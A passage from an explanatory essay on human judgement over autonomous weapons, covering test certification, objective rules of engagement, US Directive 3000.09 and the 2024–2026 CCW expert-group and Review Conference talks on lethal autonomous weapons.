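But a certificate can cover only the conditions tested. A weapon that passed in summer may fail in snow, and a software update may introduce new errors. A commander also cannot learn from a certificate whether a school has reopened next to this evening's target. She would still need someone to check the local facts and decide whether they fell within the tested conditions. Cummings's standard also requires a comparison with people doing the same task, and Trabucco and Heller found no such systematic comparison for the law of war.

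A related proposal would replace the operator's subjective judgement with objective rules of engagement. Trsek suggests that commanders set a required confidence for each type of target, which is a step towards this. Two operators may disagree about whether a lorry "looks hostile", but not about whether its confidence score is above 0.95 and it is inside the permitted area. Officers can also examine such rules before the attack and check afterwards whether the weapon followed them.

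Fixed rules cannot remove judgement altogether, for the reasons Suchman gave. Somebody still has to choose the number and recognise cases that no rule covers. A rule that permits an attack on any vehicle carrying a long tube would permit an attack on the pipe lorry every time.

Such rules are safer when they can only prevent an attack. Suppose commanders had forbidden anyone to call vehicles an imminent threat unless the vehicles could arrive within 30 minutes at the speed measured so far. The convoy in Uruzgan needed at least 48 minutes at a speed it had rarely exceeded, so this rule would probably have stopped the strike, or at least made someone explain why it did not apply. The rule would sometimes protect real fighters too, but the crew could attack later if they kept coming.

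### What governments have agreed

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09. Sari (2026) still cites the version of 25 January 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

The directive's categories broadly match the three arrangements. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets people intervene to end an engagement. Other autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised defences against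 incoming attacks. The directive also requires realistic testing, so it combines some of what Cummings wants with a flexible form of human control. It is Pentagon policy, so it binds American forces but not other countries, and the Pentagon can change it.

International discussions on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement in a non-binding "rolling text". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recorded only provisional consensus, with no part considered agreed until the whole text was.

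The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, excludes weapons whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. It says that other systems need human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, but not constant direct control. The appropriate level depends on the circumstances and what the weapon can do. People and states always remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

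The draft also requires a responsible chain of command, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this phrase could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, as the ICRC believes, or only that a person must answer for an assessment that a machine helped to make. The wording states had converged on therefore does not resolve the dispute about activation.

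The experts' draft report of July 2026 kept the requirement for human judgement and control, along with practical measures for applying it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a provision from earlier versions that limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

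The delegates also debated the order of the words. Greece said it preferred the original wording but could accept "control and human judgment", according to an automatic transcript published by the UN. In another UN transcript (2026), the group's chair reported that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, without deciding whether the elements should become binding law.

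That question went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Countries there agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) by CNA, the Singaporean news outlet, not the American institute. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

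Most countries wanted more than this. The ICRC noted that 163 states had backed negotiations the previous month in a UN General Assembly committee. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Mother Jones lists the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents of quick binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. In the meantime, the existing law of armed conflict still applies to these weapons, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).
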